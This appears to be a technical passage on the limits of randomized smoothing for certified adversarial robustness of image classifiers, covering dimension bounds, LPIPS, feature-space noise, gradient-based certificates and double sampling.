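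The certificates are limited by how much fine detail the label depends on. The dimension d measures this only roughly, because some pixels can be redundant. Suppose a designer replaces each pixel in every image with four identical copies. This quadruples d and doubles every l2 distance. The designer can then double σ without losing information, because the base classifier can average the four copies. As a result, the certified l2 radius doubles and the l∞ radius stays the same.

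Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that, on real datasets, certified l2 radii are similar for small and large images, so the l∞ radii shrink by the full factor of √d.

### Distances that contain all small pixel changes

The first step of Blum and colleagues' proof works for any set of allowed changes, so the limit extends beyond norms. If every l∞ change of size ε stays within r of the original input under another distance, then a certificate of radius greater than r in that distance is also an l∞ certificate of size ε, so it needs at least as much noise as an l∞ certificate of that size requires.

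Cosine distance on raw pixels is one example. If a photograph's vector has length 200, changing each value by up to 8 grey levels rotates the vector by at most 3.5 degrees. Certifying robustness within that angle is therefore at least as hard as certifying it against l∞ changes of 8 grey levels.

An ideal perceptual distance would have the same problem, because it would be small for every invisible change. If the invisible changes include all patterns of up to 8 grey levels, Gaussian noise again needs σ = 5.2 at p_A = 0.99, so useful levels of pixel noise could not certify the distance. If they include only patterns of one grey level, an l2 radius of 1.52 and σ = 0.65 are enough. But an ideal distance would also have to be small for small shifts, slight brightening and many other changes that are much larger in l2.

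Long changes require very large noise only if they point in many directions. By the same proof, if a threat model contains b changes of l2 length L at right angles to one another, the mean squared length of the noise must be at least bL²(1 − δ)/(200δ²). Brightening a whole photograph can be a far longer change than the l∞ attack, but random brightness covers it with much less noise because it is a single direction, while the l∞ attack includes at least 75,000 directions at right angles to one another.

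LPIPS is not an ideal distance in this sense. Attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels fooled Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier on images with an LPIPS certificate, so the attacked images must have been outside the certified LPIPS ball. The containment argument therefore does not apply to LPIPS at that radius. The obstacle to certifying LPIPS with pixel noise is still that different images can have identical features.

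No lower bound designed for LPIPS or another distance that is not a norm appears to have followed by late 2026.

### Moving the noise or using invariances

The l∞ bounds assume that the certificate covers every small pixel change and that it uses only the class probabilities. Adding noise to features instead of pixels changes neither assumption if the goal is still l∞ robustness. Suppose φ(x) consists of the average of each 16 by 16 block in each colour channel, which gives 588 values. An attack of 8 grey levels changes φ(x) by at most 0.76 in l2 distance, so noise with σ = 0.33 is enough to certify against it at p_A = 0.99.

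Averaging pixel noise of 5.2 over the same blocks also gives 0.33, so the noisy averages are the same in both cases and the lower noise level is not a real saving. The feature map gives the base classifier a cleaner input and an easier training problem, but it discards all finer detail.

Several methods reduce the dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an l2 certificate for the full image, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) partitions the input. Projected smoothing keeps a few hundred directions. All of them depend on the reduced input retaining enough information to predict the label. With a learned encoder, the encoder limits the certificate instead, because its features must barely change under every small pixel change.

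Adding noise to transformation parameters avoids the limit only because the certificate covers a much smaller set of changes, with one dimension per parameter.

Making a classifier invariant to known transformations reduces the dimension only by the number of directions those transformations cover. A cloud of 1,000 points has 3,000 dimensions, and rotations and translations account for six of them, so the limit still applies in the other 2,994 for a classifier that is invariant to both.

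Adding heavy noise and keeping only the noisy copies that the classifier can still recognize gains little under the correction from Khilji and colleagues, which counts the discarded copies too. If a filter discards nine out of ten copies and one class wins 90% of the rest, the valid radius can be as small as 0.49σ, compared with the 1.28σ calculated from the 90% vote alone. Denoising every copy can raise p_A, but it cannot restore information that the noise has removed.

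### Using the gradient

The 2020 bounds must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities. More information about the actual classifier rules some of these out. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) adds the gradient of class A's probability at x, which gives the direction in which that probability increases fastest and the rate of increase.

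For Gaussian noise, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary, which also gives the steepest gradient possible at a given p_A. Measuring a smaller gradient rules out that classifier. If the gradient is zero, the worst remaining classifier answers A only between two parallel boundaries, one on each side of x. The certified l2 radius then grows from 1.28σ to 1.64σ at p_A = 0.9, and from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at p_A = 0.6.

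These gains do not remove the dimension limit. When the gradient is zero, the certified region is still an l2 ball, so the l∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d. If the gradient is as steep as possible, the boundary must be flat, and the certified region is everything on one side of it. With R as the ordinary l2 radius, the l∞ radius then ranges from R/√d, if the gradient involves all pixel values equally, to R, if it involves only one.

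Mohapatra and colleagues report substantial experimental gains for l1 attacks and for l2 attacks on a single colour channel, but smaller gains for general l2 attacks. Li and colleagues describe the improvement from gradients as relatively marginal in practice and note that it requires many samples.

In principle, using further derivatives removes the limit. A function smoothed with Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all its derivatives at x together determine its value at every other input. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results cannot extend to certificates that use higher-order information. But computation then becomes the obstacle. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the second derivatives alone are 11 billion different numbers, and the procedure would have to estimate each one from noisy votes.

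Later work uses other facts about the base model. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius from a Lipschitz limit on the base classifier, so the classifier can no longer be an arbitrary network. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) considers models that output a number. If this number has a variance of at most C under Gaussian noise, an attack of l2 length r can change the smoothed output by at most √(C · (exp(r²/σ²) − 1)). This bound depends on the attack only through its l2 length, and adding the gradient tightens it.

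### Using several kinds of noise

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, separate the noise used for prediction from the noise used to gather information for the certificate. The smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same, but the method also measures how the base classifier responds to other noise distributions. The certificate then only has to cover the worst case among base classifiers that would respond the same way.

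Cone-shaped class regions show how much a certificate can miss when it uses only one noise distribution. With uniform noise over a ball, the standard certificate cannot account for how sharply the boundary curves. In high dimensions, its lower bound on the probability of the correct class after an attack can be near 0 when the true value is near 1. If the boundary is already known to be a cone with its tip at x, two noise distributions of different sizes are enough to find the cone's angle and compute this probability exactly.

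Ettedgui and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10 classifiers. If the standard certificate were optimal, the probability of the correct class would have to fall as the noise ball grew. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, this probability rose when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05.

Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the exact answer for any boundary. In the proof, they cover the space with a grid of small cubes and measure the classifier's response to uniform noise in each. Even two cubes along each axis would require about 10⁹²⁵ distributions for a CIFAR-10 image. Computation is therefore again the limit, unless prior knowledge about the boundary reduces the number. They leave a practical implementation to future work.

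In double sampling, Li and colleagues measure the vote under the smoothing noise and under only one extra distribution, a version of that noise restricted to shorter vectors. They prove that the certified l2 radius can be at least 0.02σ√d for large d, which gives an l∞ radius of 0.02σ regardless of dimension. If the theorem's conditions held on ImageNet, σ = 1.57 would cover the attack of 8 grey levels.

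The smoothing noise must be a generalized Gaussian whose length varies widely between draws, since ordinary Gaussian noise has almost the same length every time. The base classifier must also make no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. Sampling cannot confirm this, because even if the classifier is correct on all 100,000 samples, its error rate could still be as high as 0.007% at 99.9% confidence.

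Li and colleagues handle such small error rates with a numerical calculation instead of the theorem. With 100,000 samples, it gave consistently larger radii than the standard certificate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is unproven whether the radii still grow in proportion to √d when there is a small error rate.
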